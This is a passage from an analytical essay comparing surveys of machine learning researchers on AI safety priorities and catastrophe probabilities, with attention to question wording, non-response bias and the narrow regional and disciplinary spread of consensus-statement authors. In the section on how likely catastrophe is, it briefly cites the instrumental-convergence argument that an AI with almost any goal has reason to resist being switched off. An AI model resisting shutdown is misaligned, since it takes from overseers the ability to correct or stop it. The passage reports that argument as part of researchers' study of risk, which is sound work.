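People who know a small field well will keep getting invited to write about it, so the overlap doesn't make the recommendations wrong. Nor does it mean that everyone else merely followed. About 105 of the 113 people in the 2025 edition had not written the Science paper, and 16 of that paper's 25 authors have no named role in either Singapore text. Surveys are the best evidence of what researchers outside these circles think.

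### The surveys

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers with papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed such authors four times and now covers six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the newest round, which came out in September 2026, though the answers date from December 2024. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a news report by the Hungarian outlet Portfolio, gives many of the figures.

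Two other surveys had different aims. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind the disagreement. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether the public debate reflected researchers' own opinions.

| Survey | Answers collected | Responses | On safety research | On catastrophe |
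|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | September–October 2019 | 524 of 3,030 (17%) | 68% want it to have more priority | Median probability of 2% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 70% want it to have more priority | 38–51% put the probability at 10% or more, depending on the question |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 2,052 of 19,874 (10%) | 72% want it to have more priority | 51% put the probability at 10% or more |
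| Field | Published in 2025 | 111 of 1,090 (10%) | 77% say technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 43% say such risks are generally overstated |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Summer 2024 | More than 4,000 (4%) | No comparable figure | 3% name existential risk as their main concern |

In these surveys, researchers agree far more about whether safety research deserves more priority than about how likely a catastrophe is. The surveys cover the two questions separately, but people often confuse them.

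### Whether safety research should get more priority

Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". They defined it as research aimed mainly at minimising the risks of AI systems rather than improving their capabilities. The share who wanted more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023, and Portfolio gives 72% for the latest round. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* used a broader definition, which included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy", and found that 68% wanted more in 2019. The majority doesn't seem to depend on the exact definition, and it supports the request that all the statements make.

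But the answer "more" covers any increase. A researcher who wants safety to rise from 2% to 3% of AI publications gives the same answer as one who wants it to get a third of every company's research budget. Respondents also didn't have to say what they would cut to make room for it. None of these surveys is known to have asked about the one-third target, and the 2023 round closed on the day the first version of the Science paper appeared.

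Support is also weaker for some of the particular problems in the statements. Grace and colleagues summarised Russell's argument that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". The 2015 agenda illustrates this problem with a vacuum cleaner, and it appears in some form in the Science paper and both Singapore texts. In 2023, 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

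That combination is reasonable if people expect the problem to become easier to study once systems are more advanced, but it suggests that some of the 70% had other kinds of safety research in mind. Zhang and colleagues asked which issues companies and governments most needed to manage carefully over the next ten years. The five highest-rated were bias in criminal justice, the safety of autonomous vehicles, failures of critical AI systems, data privacy and mass surveillance. The Asilomar principles cover most of these, but not bias.

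The surveys offer less support for slowing AI down. In the latest AI Impacts round, according to Portfolio, 34% said faster progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% said slower progress, and 29% preferred the current speed. In October 2026, nearly 40% of 103 researchers in an online poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but the sample is too small to show a trend. The Science paper called for governments to be ready to halt development in response to worrying capabilities. Someone who prefers the current speed could also support that, but the surveys still provide less backing for a halt than for research.

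### How likely catastrophe is

Estimates of catastrophe depend on how the question is worded. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". When the question was about future AI advances causing this, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. When it added a limit of 100 years, 41% did. When it specified that the cause would be people's inability to control advanced AI, 51% did.

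The last result is odd because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, and the gap is small enough that chance could explain it. A specific story may also make a disaster easier to imagine. Either way, 5% and 10% aren't measurements of the risk. The median answer to the general question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, which is better evidence of rising concern than of the size of the risk.

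Other groups give very different answers. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while AI experts estimated 3%. In a survey of language researchers the same year, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. These figures can't be meaningfully averaged because they concern different events and deadlines.

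The highest figures come from a Delphi study, a method that none of the consensus statements used. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under business as usual. If those 18 risks were independent and each had a chance of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one catastrophe by then would be 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers the total. The study's threshold for catastrophe is also far below extinction, since a financial loss of more than $100 billion qualifies even if nobody dies. The study does show that several hundred experts will complete a Delphi process on AI risk, and its published ratings are detailed enough to rank the risks.

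Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* uses her survey with O'Donovan and others to suggest that most researchers are not. Portfolio reports that only 3% of respondents put existential risk first when they could describe their concerns in their own words. This is good evidence that the subject isn't on most researchers' minds, but it doesn't contradict the AI Impacts results. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes, which are already doing harm. AI Impacts' respondents have similar worries. In the latest round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a very powerful AI with the wrong goals.

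Field's results are the most useful for understanding how people with opposing views can support the same statement. In his survey, 77% of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks", but 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42% that artificial general intelligence is too far away to be worth worrying about. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth must have thought both that researchers should be concerned and that the risks are overstated. The 2015 letter appealed to people like this because it called for research without giving a probability of catastrophe. None of the later statements gives one either, so the surveys can't show whether their signatories and authors have typical views on how likely a catastrophe is.

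Many respondents also didn't know the theory behind the more alarming scenarios. Field found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This is the 2015 agenda's point that a system with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off. The people least familiar with such concepts were also the least concerned. Field concludes that better explanations are needed, but the lack of concern may instead explain the unfamiliarity, since people who already find the risk implausible have little reason to read about it. Someone who trusts specialists can dismiss the uninformed answers, but a sceptic can reply that the specialists chose the field because they were worried.

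### Who answers and who gets invited

About 90% of the people AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey didn't answer. Among those who did, 72% favoured more safety research. Support among non-respondents would have to be below about 48% for there to be no majority overall, which is possible but would be a large difference. The finding that half of researchers put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more is much less robust. Because 51% of respondents gave such an estimate, a slightly lower share among non-respondents would remove the majority.

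In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace defends the method, mainly using the 2023 round. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers paid participants and sent many reminders. About 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because the questions on extinction annoyed them. Only about a tenth said they had thought a great deal about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about these effects little or very little gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as everyone else. This is strong evidence that safety enthusiasts didn't produce the result, but it doesn't show what people who ignored the invitation think.

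Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, was one of those people. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she said that she doesn't usually respond when strangers email her asking for more work, and that she suspected the survey attracted more junior researchers. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in their own sample, where respondents had less influential publication records than non-respondents and were more likely to work at universities. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to estimates of extremely bad outcomes.

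The AI Impacts survey probably also includes too few researchers from the leading companies, which have been publishing less at the conferences from which it draws its list. Field's sample includes too many safety researchers. They make up about 9% of the total, and he recruited most of them through a fellowship programme on AI safety. On a scale from 1 to 5, their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. His overall figures therefore probably understate how sceptical ordinary machine learning researchers are of these risks.

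Non-response could bias a survey in either direction, but the biases in the statements mostly favour agreement. A researcher who considers safety research a waste of money can say so in a questionnaire but has little reason to fly to Singapore to discuss which kinds to fund. Those who do attend have to raise any objections in front of colleagues and the host. The 90% vote at Asilomar and the Science paper's author list both leave out the views of people who stayed away.

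The people who run the surveys also have their own views on AI risk. Jan Brauner, who coordinated the Science paper with Mindermann, was a joint senior author of the AI Impacts paper, and Benjamin Weinstein-Raun, another of its authors, contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Jack Stilgoe, who had called the Asilomar principles speculative, co-wrote the survey in which hardly anyone put existential risk first. These ties don't invalidate the answers, but each team's questions produced headline figures that suited its members' views. AI Impacts asked all respondents for the probability of extinction or a similar outcome, while Stilgoe's team let respondents raise the subject themselves.

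### Regions and disciplines

None of the *Science* authors worked in India, Japan, South Korea, Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America. The Singapore meetings filled some of these gaps, but the academic contributors to the 2026 edition still come only from universities in Singapore, China, the United States and Britain, and from Mila in Canada.

These gaps matter because opinions differ by region. Grace and colleagues found in three surveys that researchers with first degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task significantly sooner than those with first degrees from North America. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, researchers who had studied in Asia also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, but were less likely to respond to the survey. A list with few Asian names could make the field look less worried than it is.

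Views on competition between the United States and China, which the Singapore organisers hoped to keep from blocking cooperation, differed as well. Zhang and colleagues asked how important it was for companies and governments to manage 13 issues carefully, on a scale from 0 to 3. Reducing the risks of this competition came last, at about 1.8. Respondents with first degrees from China gave it 2.26 and those with European degrees 1.59. (The low overall score may partly reflect doubt that companies and governments could do much about it.)

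The contributors come from a narrower range of disciplines than the statements cover. Most of the Science authors are computer scientists. The Singapore texts discuss mental health and biological threats, but neither edition lists anyone affiliated with a hospital or a public health agency. The lists don't give people's fields, so the university contributors may include a psychologist or a biologist.

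The surveys don't fill this gap, because most sample people who publish on machine learning. Mitchell objected that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might have given more weight to discrimination and surveillance. Including those authors would make the sample more representative of people who study AI's effects, but they would still be a small minority if the organisers invited every author from every conference.
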